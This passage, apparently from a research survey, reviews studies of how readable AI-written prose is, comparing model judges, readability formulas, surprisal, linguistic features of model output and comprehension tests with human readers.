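- Elicited reasoning: a model without such training has to write an analysis first.
- Two-pass: the model analyses the text in one call and rates it in a second, with the analysis in front of it.

Compared with direct answers, native reasoning raised the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of texts and the assigned one by an average of 0.136. Elicited reasoning raised it by 0.006, and the two-pass method lowered it by 0.004. According to the paper's abstract, "Chain-of-Thought (CoT) prompting" brings significant improvements, but these results support that claim only for models trained to reason, and the comparison was possible for only two of the five models.

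Giving the judge examples helped less: one labelled text per level raised the average rank correlation from 0.603 to 0.646, and second and third examples did not raise it further. The first example raised the correlation by 0.080 when the model answered directly, but by only 0.016 when it was already reasoning.

The researchers ran their best set-up, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B with native reasoning and one example per level, on the complete collections.

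| Collection | Best judge set-up | Best formula or count |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela, news rewritten for US grades 2 to 12 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| OneStopEnglish, news at three learner levels | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| WeeBit, texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slovene schoolbooks, grades 1 to 13 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Average sentence length alone gave the best result in the right-hand column on all three English collections. It looks better on Newsela than it should, because the editors who rewrote those articles for younger pupils partly did so by shortening sentences.

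The judge was much worse at naming a text's exact level than at ranking texts by level. On OneStopEnglish, its score for exact levels was 0.36, hardly better than guessing among the three levels. When Thieffry and Martinc ran this set-up twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and context lengths, 23% of the labels changed and the rank correlation shifted by 0.122. They warn against interpreting differences between set-ups that are smaller than that. The average gain from native reasoning is only just larger, although an average over many runs should be steadier than a single run.

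### Judging a model's own prose

A model judge may rate a passage as easy because it resembles the model's own writing. This problem is almost inevitable with surprisal. A model writes by drawing words from its own probabilities, so its output tends to be predictable to it, and Černý and colleagues cite earlier work that found low surprisal in machine-generated text generally. A low score therefore shows that the text is typical of a model, which doesn't help determine whether a person can follow it.

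A prompted judge may overrate clarity because it shares the writing model's knowledge and habits. A model that writes "gated on the stale flag" can presumably interpret the phrase, and may rate it as clear for a reader who would be lost. An instruction to imagine a non-expert might help. The best judge in Cachola and colleagues' study gave computer science abstracts an average of 1.31 out of 5, so it could at least identify academic writing as unsuitable for the public. But the long technical terms in an abstract are easier to notice than words like "guard", "flag" and "path".

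None of the four studies of judges in this section measured this bias. Cachola and colleagues' judges rated summaries by human experts and by GPT-3, which wasn't one of the judges. Klein and colleagues used newspaper articles that teachers had simplified, and the other two studies also used existing collections that their judges hadn't written.

Testing whether a judge favors its own reports requires human readers, because a judge that rates its reports above another model's may be right that they are clearer. A researcher could have two models explain the same bug fixes, give people comprehension questions about all the reports, and then have both models rate them all. A biased judge would rate its own reports higher than readers' answers justify. Until a developer has run such a test, using a judge from a different model family would be safer, though models with similar training data may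 miss the same problems.

### Agreement with readers' ratings

Cachola and colleagues compared eight formulas and five model judges to see which best matches people's opinions of plain-language summaries. They used the average ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers, which people in an earlier study had rated from 1 to 5 for reading ease. The Pearson correlation in the table measures how closely scores and ratings rise together, while Kendall's tau measures only how consistently they put pairs of summaries in the same order. The formulas' signs are set so that a positive number always means agreement.

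| Score | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (judge) | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 7B (judge) | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B (judge) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B (judge) | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 | 0.08 |
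| Spache | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 | −0.03 |

Every model judge beat every formula on both measures. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular score in the plain-language papers the team surveyed, came fifth among the eight formulas. The order of the judges means little, since Llama 3.3 70B came first on one measure and fourth on the other.

The sample is small. If the summaries are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval around the best correlation runs from 0.36 to 0.71, but the summaries describe only ten papers, so they aren't fully independent. The team also tried three prompts and reported the one that did best on these same summaries, so the judges would probably do a little worse on new texts.

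Disagreements between the two kinds of score are easier to interpret. Flesch-Kincaid put a medical abstract about "GCDC" levels at grade 10, because it counts acronyms as short words, and a children's summary about wind power at grade 16. The judge gave the abstract 1 out of 5 and the summary 4. Across ten collections of science writing, Flesch-Kincaid ranked the computer science abstracts second easiest, ahead of press releases and science news, while the judge ranked them hardest. No readers rated these collections for the study, but the formula's ranking is hard to believe.

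### Agreement with eye movements

Klein and colleagues tested scores against the effort of reading a text, which is a different outcome from readers' opinions of it. Their data came from 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading 30 *Guardian* articles. Each of the 162 paragraphs had an original version and one simplified by experienced language teachers. On average, about 106 people read each version while an eye-tracker recorded how long they looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back.

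This design let the team hold the subject matter fixed. For each scoring method they calculated

agreement = correlation(score of original − score of simplified version, effort on original − effort on simplified version).

The more simplification eased reading, the more a good score should change. Overall, simplification cut reading time by about 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers.

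The team tested 20 readability methods, including six formulas, two commercial systems that schools use, and six model judges, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all correlated weakly with readers' eye movements, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Newer methods did no better than old ones. Average word length, word frequency and surprisal generally did as well or better, and surprisal from a model with only 70 million parameters tended to do best. The results were similar for native and non-native speakers.

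Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the highest Pearson correlation in Cachola and colleagues' study, was one of the six. The two studies' results are compatible because the science summaries differed in how much background they required, which judges seem good at detecting, while the *Guardian* pairs have nearly the same content and differ mainly in wording. When Klein and colleagues compared different texts directly instead, the correlations rose for most readability methods, especially the formulas, which suggests that these scores partly reflect a text's topic. The judges did about as badly with ratings from 1 to 100 as with school grades, so a coarse scale doesn't fully explain their poor results.

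### Which scores are valid for which outcome

Text that takes less effort to read isn't always understood better. Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which native-speaking adults read simplified texts much more easily but answered comprehension questions hardly any better. A reader may work harder on a difficult text and still understand it, or easily read a phrase like "within the prescribed time limits" without asking what the limits are. Eye movements can also reflect interest in a topic or familiarity with it.

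The evidence from this section and from the history of the formulas differs by outcome:

| Score | Levels assigned by teachers, publishers or annotators | Readers' ratings | Eye movements | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Good on some English collections, poor on Slovene schoolbooks | Weak, with Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau best | Weak, with the same two best | Designers fitted several of them to test results, but rewriting to improve the score barely helped readers |
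| Surprisal | About equal to formulas when combined with sentence length | No result in these studies | Best overall | No result in these studies |
| Model judges | Good at ordering texts, poor at exact levels | Moderate, from one set of 60 summaries | Weak | No result in these studies |

A developer has some reason to use surprisal from a small model to predict which of two drafts will read more smoothly. A model judge is the better choice for sorting thousands of documents by how much background they require. Neither method has been shown to predict whether someone reading an agent's report would learn that an error had happened. These results also come mostly from news, schoolbooks and science writing, so even the stronger correlations may not hold for a coding agent's closing message.

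## Linguistic studies of AI writing style

Linguists count individual constructions, such as passives or nouns built from verbs, and compare how often people and models use them. This is more specific than a readability formula or a surprisal score, which gives a text a single number. Psycholinguists have measured how difficult some of these constructions are for readers, so the counts can suggest which ones make AI prose hard to follow.

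### The noun-heavy style of 2024 models

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and AI models continue the same texts. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts by people, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They split the opening of each text into two chunks of about 500 words, gave six models the first chunk, and had each model write the next 500 words. They then compared the models' writing with the human author's second chunk. All six models gave a usable answer for 8,290 of the texts. The team had first done the same with 12,000 texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, but built the new collection because that corpus leaves out ten words in every 200, which creates gaps in the sentences.

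The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Llama 3. Each size of Llama came both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which Meta had trained further to follow requests. A program then counted how often each of 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber appeared per 1,000 words.

The instruction-tuned models wrote two to five times as many present participial clauses as people did. GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two. The models used nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs, such as "destruction" and "consumption") one and a half to two times as often as people did. Both GPT-4o models used words like "camaraderie", "palpable" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as the human writers.

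The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates than the instruction-tuned versions did, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attribute the style to instruction tuning and not just to the texts the models first learned from. They could compare the two versions only for Llama, because OpenAI offers GPT-4o only in its instruction-tuned form.

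A classifier using only the 66 rates identified the correct source, out of people and the six models, for 66% of the texts, compared with 14% expected from guessing. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the AI texts as human. This result doesn't show how difficult the texts are to read, because a text that is easy to identify can also be easy to read.

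Later work supports the finding about nouns better than the one about participles. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays by language models had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and 50% fewer pronouns than essays by people. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) did not confirm that participial modifiers are typical of AI text, possibly because its data included older models such as LLaMa 65B, which had no instruction tuning.

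Reinhart and colleagues call the style "informationally dense", but they didn't test it on readers. Some of its habits might help readers, since GPT-4o used passives that don't name the actor about half as often as people did. Critics of AI prose in that period often complained that it was empty. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme, describes it as "a lot of words that don't say anything". The opaque version of the invented agent report, by contrast, uses too few words.

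### Six features and their cost to readers

Clark and colleagues looked for signs of this second fault. They chose constructions that are known to slow readers and that they would expect to find if training had pushed models to say more in fewer words. The examples below come from the models' replies unless another source is named.

A rare word pair is two adjacent words that never occur together in a reference collection of human text. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" in a coding session. Programmers call a failing test red, so this probably means each new test failed on the old code, as it should. Rare pairs take longer to read, as surprisal predicts. Clark and colleagues count these pairs and also calculate perplexity with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it.

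*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models overuse stock phrases. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its large collection of AI text and 870 times in the human one. This is compatible with the finding that models favour rare wording, because a model may repeat phrases that people hardly ever use, as Opus 5 did when it used its odd wording four times in that one session.

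A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. Readers have to keep the first word in mind until they reach the second, and longer gaps put more strain on memory. For example, eight words separate "guitar" from "teaches" in Claude Sonnet 5's sentence "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords".

"The job you hate" contains an object relative clause, "you hate", in which the job is the object of "hate" and "that" is left out. Readers usually find object relatives harder than subject relatives such as "the job that pays well", partly because the word order is less usual. Leaving out "that" also removes a sign that a new clause is starting. When such clauses sit inside one another, they can be extremely hard to understand, as in this sentence from *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*: "The patient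 the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." But the same paper notes that readers can cope with a doubly nested sentence if the innermost subject is a pronoun. Most of the AI examples that Clark and colleagues print have pronoun subjects, so "the job you hate" probably gives readers very little difficulty.

Stacked nouns are three or more nouns in a row that modify one another, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator". Readers have to work out which nouns belong together. The headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which Clark and colleagues cite, could mean that the squad helps someone bitten by a dog or that it helps a dog bite someone. Grouping the nouns is easy when they include a familiar pair like "horror movie", but takes more effort in Kimi K2.5's phrase "class-time shutdown requirement".

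The next feature is the verb made from a noun, as in "calendar it", which is three words shorter than "put it in your calendar". Readers can interpret new verbs of this kind, but a noun in a verb's position makes them re-evaluate the sentence's structure. But the count also includes well-established verbs that few adult readers would find difficult, such as "mirrors", "cushions" and "pooling" in the printed examples.

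Finally, a model may give an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a person or an animal, as in "this asymmetry bites". Readers use whether something is alive to work out who is doing what. Without helpful context, a mismatch can produce a P600, a brain response that researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence. The reader's background matters too, because many programmers find it ordinary to say that code "swallows" an error.

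### Chats, coding sessions and essays

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were large and recent: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base, Instruct and Think versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B. The Think version generates reasoning before its answer.

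| Setting | AI text | Task | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 120 conversations with 12 models | Talk about one of ten topics, such as taking up the guitar at 40 | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 45 sessions with the nine large models | Find and fix bugs in one of five public repositories, then answer the owner's questions | Posts on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site |
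| Essay | 980 essays by all 14 models | Write ten essays for each of seven school assignments | 2,934 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, each with a mark of 5 or 6 out of 6 |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the chats and coding sessions. For the coding sessions, the researchers told it to act as a developer who owns the repository but doesn't know every part of the code, and to ask for explanations in plain terms. A coding session could run to 11 rounds of work and a chat to 12 replies. The researchers analysed only the last text the model being studied wrote in each turn, leaving out its reasoning and its notes between tool uses. They also removed blocks of code and replaced file names and other bits of code with a placeholder, so high counts in the coding sessions reflect the prose around the code.

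The human texts match the AI texts only roughly. Film characters rarely give each other advice on subjects such as money market funds, so an AI chat about a practical subject such as renting a home may contain many word pairs that never occur in subtitles. A difference in style may also explain some of the gap between AI chats and subtitles. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) placed texts on Biber's scale from involved to informational and found that the spoken conversation produced by every model it tested was less involved than that of real speakers.

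Student essays match the AI essays more closely, since both answer the same assignments. But the students were schoolchildren, and the models weren't told to write like students. An experienced adult essayist might also use more unusual word combinations than a 14-year-old.

### Correcting for sentence length

Long sentences leave room for long dependencies. A model that wrote longer sentences would therefore score worse on dependency length even if it arranged its words just as people do. Clark and colleagues remove this effect by sorting sentences into five groups by length, from 1–5 words up to 21–30 words, and dropping anything longer. They find the average dependency length in each group, then combine the averages using the same weights for every writer:

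standardised length = sum over groups of (Wikipedia's share of dependencies in the group × the writer's average in the group).

Suppose there were only two groups, short sentences and long ones, and two writers both averaged 2 words per dependency in the short sentences and 3 in the long ones. One writer has 80% of their dependencies in short sentences and the other has 20%, so their uncorrected averages are 2.2 and 2.8. If Wikipedia has 30% of its dependencies in short sentences, both writers get a corrected average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7. The correction removes the difference between them, which came entirely from sentence length.

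It also excludes sentences of more than 30 words, where long dependencies may hurt comprehension most. A model that wrote a few very long sentences could therefore score better on this measure than its readers would think it deserved.

### Translating there and back

Even a well-matched human text differs in content from the AI text. To keep the content roughly the same, Clark and colleagues used the translation model NLLB-200 to translate each AI sentence into Japanese and back into English, a long-established way to produce paraphrases. For example, "The retry path swallows it" might return as "The retry path ignores it". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model that wrote the text could have expressed roughly the same content without it.

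Translation systems favor common forms and remove much of a writer's individual style, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. A good novelist's prose would presumably also contain fewer rare word pairs after being translated into Japanese and back. The result for relative clauses is especially doubtful. Japanese has no equivalent of the relative pronoun "that", so whether it appears in the final English version depends largely on the translation model. The meaning can also change, for example if "swallows an error" becomes "ignores an error", since code must catch an error to swallow it but not to ignore it.

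For the small models, Llama and the Olmo base model, the round trip had little or no effect on rare word pairs and perplexity. This is some evidence that translation alone did not cause the changes in the other models' text, although the small models' prose may already have been so ordinary that the translation model had little to normalise. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one model's change. Clark and colleagues report the comparison only for models, so it does not show how much ordinary human writing, such as the student essays, would change under the same process.

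### What the models wrote

The table summarises the results for the nine large models.

| Feature | Compared with human text | Compared with the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | All nine use more, in essays | Almost all use more, in every setting |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | All nine use more, in essays | Most use more |
| Verbs made from nouns | No general excess reported | Most use more |
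| Object relatives without "that" | Most use more, in chat | Most use more |
| Long dependencies | Longer for most, in chat | Longer in chat and coding, but the same or slightly shorter in essays |
| Stacked nouns | Most use more, in chat | More in chat and coding, with few clear changes in essays |

The two results that hold for all nine models come only from essays. The other settings had no human figure for rare pairs, because the subtitles and StackExchange posts already served as the reference collections. The researchers also didn't count the two verb features in those collections. The paper's strongest comparison with people is therefore with schoolchildren, and it doesn't include coding, where an unclear report can do practical harm.

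None of these comparisons shows how large the gap is relative to ordinary variation between human texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this variation by dividing the difference between AI and human text by a measure of how much two consecutive chunks of human text normally differ. Applying this method to the six features would show which differences are large compared with the normal variation in human writing.

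The finding about stacked nouns may not extend to other genres. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more compounds in human-written scientific texts than in those that language models had modified, even though the modified texts had a denser vocabulary.

Among the Olmo models, round-trip translation changed the base model's text least, Instruct's more, and Think's most, as much as it changed text from the big commercial models. The comparison is useful because all three Olmo models have seven billion parameters and come from the same developer. It isn't quite clean, because the base model wrote only essays and a technical mismatch made Olmo Think use its default system prompt (the standing instructions that open a conversation) instead of the researchers' prompt.

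Llama's results differ between the two main studies. Reinhart and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models wrote much less like people than the base versions did. Clark and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was among the models closest to the student essays on rare wording and on the two verb features. The studies used different versions of Llama and counted different things, but the contrast suggests that the noun-heavy style of 2024 and the newer compressed style are distinct. Instruction tuning alone may produce the noun-heavy style. Clark and colleagues link the compressed style to training that rewards correct answers, and they tested part of that explanation in a separate training experiment.

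Essays showed smaller changes than chats and coding sessions on most features. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because long exchanges put more pressure on a model to compress, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. But the settings also differ in many other ways, including formality. Comparing the first and twelfth replies in the same chat would be a better test, because the model and topic would stay the same.

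Claude Opus 5.5 used the difficult features less than its predecessor, Opus 5. The study compared the two models in three settings on seven measures, two for rare wording and one for each of the other five features. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons, and in eight the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, because one unusual sentence can raise several measures, and each model completed only five coding sessions. Still, this is some of the least confounded evidence in the study, because both models had the same tasks and the same simulated user, and the result doesn't depend on a human baseline or a translation. At least among Anthropic's models, a more capable model doesn't necessarily use more of these features.

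### From features to difficulty

Nobody tested whether readers could understand these texts. Clark and colleagues argue that the features are hard for readers and that models overuse them, so the models' text is likely to be harder for readers too. Their counts support the claim about overuse, but the evidence that the features are hard comes from other researchers' experiments. Many of those experiments used sentences written for the purpose, and an agent's report may give readers more help from context. A construction can also slow people down without confusing them, just as simplifying a text can speed up reading without much improving comprehension.

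The sample is also narrow. The 1,428 chat replies cover only ten topics, the coding sessions used five repositories, all in Python, and everything is in English. Clark and colleagues list the small number of starting prompts among their limitations. Simulating the user may also affect the results. A confused person would probably say so or give up, and either response would change the model's next message. A language model playing a developer may interpret "verified red" correctly and carry on, so nothing prompts the other model to explain the phrase.

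More seriously, the features measure what is on the page, while much of an opaque text's difficulty comes from what is missing. In the opaque version of the invented report, an inanimate retry path "swallows" something, and "gated" is arguably a verb made from a noun. An editor could remove both:

> The guard depends on the stale flag. It disappears in the retry path.

This version would score better on the two verb features, and it has short dependencies, no stack of three nouns and no relative clause, but hardly any reader would notice the improvement. A product manager would still not know what a guard or a stale flag is, or what "it" refers to, and the report still doesn't mention an error.

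### Legal prose as a test with readers

Research on contracts shows how to test whether the features counted in a text make it difficult to understand. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, first counted difficult features in a large collection of text, as Clark and colleagues did. Across about 10 million words, contracts contained far more rare jargon, passives, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses than nine other genres of English. According to MIT News, the other genres included film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers, and the contracts came to about 3.5 million words.

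A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause and pushes apart words that belong together. *The language faculty that wasn't* gives two sentences with roughly the same content:

- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

Most people follow the first sentence easily but get lost in the second, where nine words separate "the dog" from its verb, "ran". Where the extra words go matters more than how many there are. According to *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*, adding phrases at the end, as in "the dog on the sidewalk near the tree", reduces comprehension only slightly, while embedding them in the centre reduces it more.

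Martínez and colleagues then ran two experiments in which 184 people read legal excerpts with and without the difficult features. Readers, including experienced ones, remembered and understood less of the versions with the features. Centre-embedding harmed recall more than the other features did. Both versions conveyed the same legal content, so the difference must come from the writing. Round-trip translation also changes the wording while keeping the content the same, but these experiments went further by testing the effect on readers.

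In Duffy and U'Ren's experiments, simpler words and shorter sentences barely improved Navy recruits' understanding. Those experiments mainly changed what readability formulas count, while Martínez and colleagues also broke up sentences whose structure strains memory, which may explain the different results. An editor who wants to help readers would do better to look for subjects separated from their verbs than to aim for a lower grade level.

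The legal study supports the concern about long dependencies in AI text and, less strongly, the concern about rare wording. It didn't cover stacked nouns, verbs made from nouns or inanimate subjects. It also doesn't show that AI prose separates subjects from verbs enough to cause the same harm, since contracts are an extreme case and the models' extra dependency length didn't appear in the essays.

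Edward Gibson told MIT News that in a 2023 follow-up study with lawyers as readers, "the lawyers overwhelmingly always wanted plain English". Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that legalese survives mainly through convenience and tradition, because contract lawyers copy from old templates. This gives reason to doubt that opaque coding reports suit programmers because they know the jargon and like brevity, since the same argument could be made for legalese. Programmers may differ from lawyers, but researchers could test this by giving programmers Opus 5's bug reports alongside versions with the difficult features edited out, and asking what each fix did.

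## Comprehension tests with human readers

Researchers have tested how well people understand text that AI models or professional editors have simplified or summarised. In some trials, readers of the simplified version answered a few more questions correctly. In others they did no better, and people who read a summary instead of the full text did worse.

### How the tests work

Researchers mostly choose among five methods, which the table applies to the invented agent report.

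| Method | Task for a reader of the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick from a list what happens to the error | Readers can guess |
| Free recall | Write down everything they remember | Repeating the wording can earn marks |
| Gap filling | Supply the missing word in "The retry path ___ it" | Readers can supply predictable words without understanding |
| Reading time | Read while a clock or eye-tracker records | Quick readers may have given up |
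| Perceived effort | Rate how hard the task was | It records an opinion |

A multiple-choice test is only as good as its wrong options. Two of the studies below use a question set called OneStopQA, in which every option has a fixed role. As Agrawal and Carpuat, in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, explain, one option is right, one suits a reader who found the relevant sentence but misunderstood it, one suits a reader who took in something else from the paragraph, and one shows no understanding. For the question "What happens to the error?", the options might be:

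- The program never reports it.
- The program corrects it by trying again.
- The program stores it with the out-of-date data.
- The program sends it to the developer.

Someone who has read only "The retry path swallows it" could easily believe that retrying fixes the error. If many readers choose that option, a researcher learns which sentence misled them.

Free recall gives readers no options to guess from, but it is harder to mark. A person can count the ideas in each answer, which takes judgment. A program can count the words that the answer shares with the text, but this rewards repeating the text as much as understanding it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) also reports that free answers from paid survey participants in pilot studies at Google were often too short to be useful, so the trial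 itself used multiple choice.

The Navy team that developed the Flesch-Kincaid formula used gap filling, in which readers restore missing words, so nobody has to write questions. But this method favours predictable wording. Most people can restore "time" in "within the prescribed ___ limits" without knowing what the limits are, so gap filling could make formulaic AI text look clearer than it is.

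Reading time and perceived effort show how much work a text takes to read, but not what the reader learned. They are most useful alongside a comprehension test, because researchers can then see whether readers know how much they have understood. Klopukh (2026), a psychology thesis on study materials from ChatGPT, measures both readers' comprehension and their judgments of their own understanding.

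The choice of participants also matters. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli points out that automatic simplification is usually evaluated by experts or online workers, and seldom by the people who most need simplified text.

### Prior knowledge, guessing and the source of the questions

To stop prior knowledge from inflating the scores, researchers can exclude people who know the subject, as well as measuring everyone's knowledge or testing a group that hasn't read the text. A simple formula allows for guessing. Suppose that readers know a fraction *k* of the answers and choose at random among *n* options for the rest. The proportion they get right is then

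*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *n*, which gives *k* = (*np* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1).

With five options and 44.3% correct, *k* is about 30%. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. A tempting wrong option breaks that assumption because it attracts readers who half understood the text.

Researchers also decide whether readers can see the text while they answer questions. Hiding it makes the score depend partly on memory. Leaving it in view lets readers search for words from the question, and Guidroz and colleagues found in their pilots that this turned the test into a search task when the text was long.

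Test results can depend on whether the questions are written from the original text or the simplified version. A question written from the original may be about a detail that the simplified version leaves out, so readers of the simplified version can lose marks even if they understood everything they read. This is reasonable if the simplified version is meant to replace the original, because those readers have missed information. But it is a poor measure of how clearly the simplified version expresses the content it does have. Questions written from the simplified version cannot show what was lost, because they only cover content that survived.

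### The Google trial

Guidroz and colleagues recruited 4,563 adults, by their account roughly ten times as many as in earlier trials. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite passages in simpler language while keeping as much of the content as possible.

The 31 passages covered six subjects and included research articles from the medical database PubMed, leases and contracts, tax advice and English literature. The researchers wrote two five-option questions per passage from the originals, without having seen the rewrites. Each participant read passages on one subject, and the team excluded people with a background in that subject. The team randomly assigned participants to see the original, the simplified version or both, and also randomized whether the text stayed in view during the questions.

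When participants could see the text while answering, those who read the originals got 44.3% of the questions right and those who read the simplified versions got 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 30% and 35%. Each participant answered about ten questions, so the average reader got 0.4 more right with the simplified text. When participants could no longer see the text, scores fell by up to about nine points for both versions, but readers of the simplified versions still scored about four points higher.

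| Subject | Texts | Gain in accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed articles | 5 | 14.6 points | Significant rise |
| Finance | 7 | 5.5 points | Significant rise |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 3.8 points | Rise, not significant |
| Law | 5 | 3.5 points | Significant rise |
| Biology | 4 | About −2 points for these two subjects together, by calculation | Significant rise |
| Literature and philosophy | 6 | (see biology) | Significant rise |

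The figure of −2 is inferred from the others. The four gains in the table average well over the overall gain of 3.9 points, so scores in biology and literature must have fallen slightly on average. A fall that small could easily be due to chance.

Only the PubMed gain is clearly more than chance, with a 95% interval of 8.7 to 20.6 points. The gains in law, finance and technology may be due to chance, although Guidroz and colleagues also call them significant. The margin of error for the whole trial is about 2.4 points. Each subject has about a sixth of the participants, so its margin should be around √6 × 2.4, or 5.8 points, which is larger than any of those three gains.

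The PubMed passages may have gained most because readers of the originals did badly on many of the questions. Across the trial, scores tended to improve more on harder questions. The largest gain, 38 points, came on a question about what happens to the lungs in people who have both fibrosis and emphysema. The original ends with "in contrast gas exchange is impaired". Gemini's version puts this in a separate sentence, "However, the lungs cannot exchange gases properly", and also explains both diseases. The rewrite of a passage about the drug semaglutide explains that the nucleus accumbens is a part of the brain involved in reward and motivation. Such explanations lengthen a text, so a writer who simplified only by cutting would leave them out.

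On scales from −2 to 2, readers of the simplified versions also rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 higher and the ease of answering the questions 0.33 higher. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. The overall averages are weak support for this, because nobody knows how many points accuracy should rise when confidence rises by 0.24. The results by subject are better evidence, because in biology and literature simplification made people more confident even though their scores, taken together, did not improve.

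The participants were paid to take a survey and had no particular wish to learn about lung disease or tax. The researchers say this probably lowered scores for every version. Someone who has just received a diagnosis would read more carefully, and could benefit either more or less from a simpler text.

### Ratings and answers for plain-language summaries

Many medical journals publish a summary for the public beside the scientific abstract. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used ratings and test questions to compare summaries written by people with those written by GPT-4.

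They took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with its published human summary. GPT-4 wrote six more for each abstract under different instructions: one emphasised simplicity, others emphasised informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source, one combined all four, and one had no special emphasis. The 150 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and had no medical training. For each summary they took a short test:

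1. With the summary in view, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5.
2. With the summary hidden, they wrote down what they remembered.
3. With the summary and the abstract side by side, they rated how informative and faithful the summary was, and whether it gave enough background.

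Readers rated GPT-4's six versions much like the human summaries. No version scored significantly higher on any quality, and only the version that emphasised informativeness scored significantly lower, on background. The version that GPT-4 wrote for simplicity received the lowest simplicity ratings. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries, so a developer who had collected only ratings would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 wrote as clearly as people did.

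Recall showed a different pattern. Readers remembered slightly more from some of GPT-4's summaries than from the human ones, though the difference was not significant. In their discussion, Guo and colleagues contradict this result by describing recall as significantly better with human summaries. They also scored recall by counting shared words, which is a weak measure of understanding.

The participants' effort was uneven. The comparison uses 1,346 complete responses, but only 459 passed the team's stricter checks, which required a correct answer to an attention question and a completion time in the middle half of the range. People who called themselves experts did worst, and about half of their responses had no correct answers. Blind guessing among four options per question would produce that result 42% of the time, so many of these people may have just clicked through. The team reports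 similar patterns in the stricter subset.

Another model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They used the same questions for all seven versions but didn't specify, in describing the procedure, which text Llama 3 worked from. If it was the human summary, that version had an advantage. The human writers may have had another advantage because they presumably knew the whole study, while GPT-4 saw only the abstract.

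People who rated a summary higher on any of the five qualities still tended to answer more questions correctly, but the relationship was weak. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a comprehension score 0.037 to 0.048 higher, or about four or five percentage points if the scores run from 0 to 1. Simplicity, the rating closest to "easy to read", was the weakest predictor, and faithfulness was the strongest. Because the relationship is so weak, ratings can fail to reflect a difference in comprehension between human and AI summaries.

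Guo and colleagues also tried to predict comprehension with ten automatic scores, but only one significantly predicted readers' answers. Perplexity, the measure of predictability based on surprisal, was among the nine that did not. To compute the score that did, a program generates questions from a reference text, and a second model tries to answer them from the summary. GPT-4's summaries scored as easier than the human-written ones on readability formulas, but readers did better on the comprehension test with the human-written ones.

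### Smoother reading and slightly better answers

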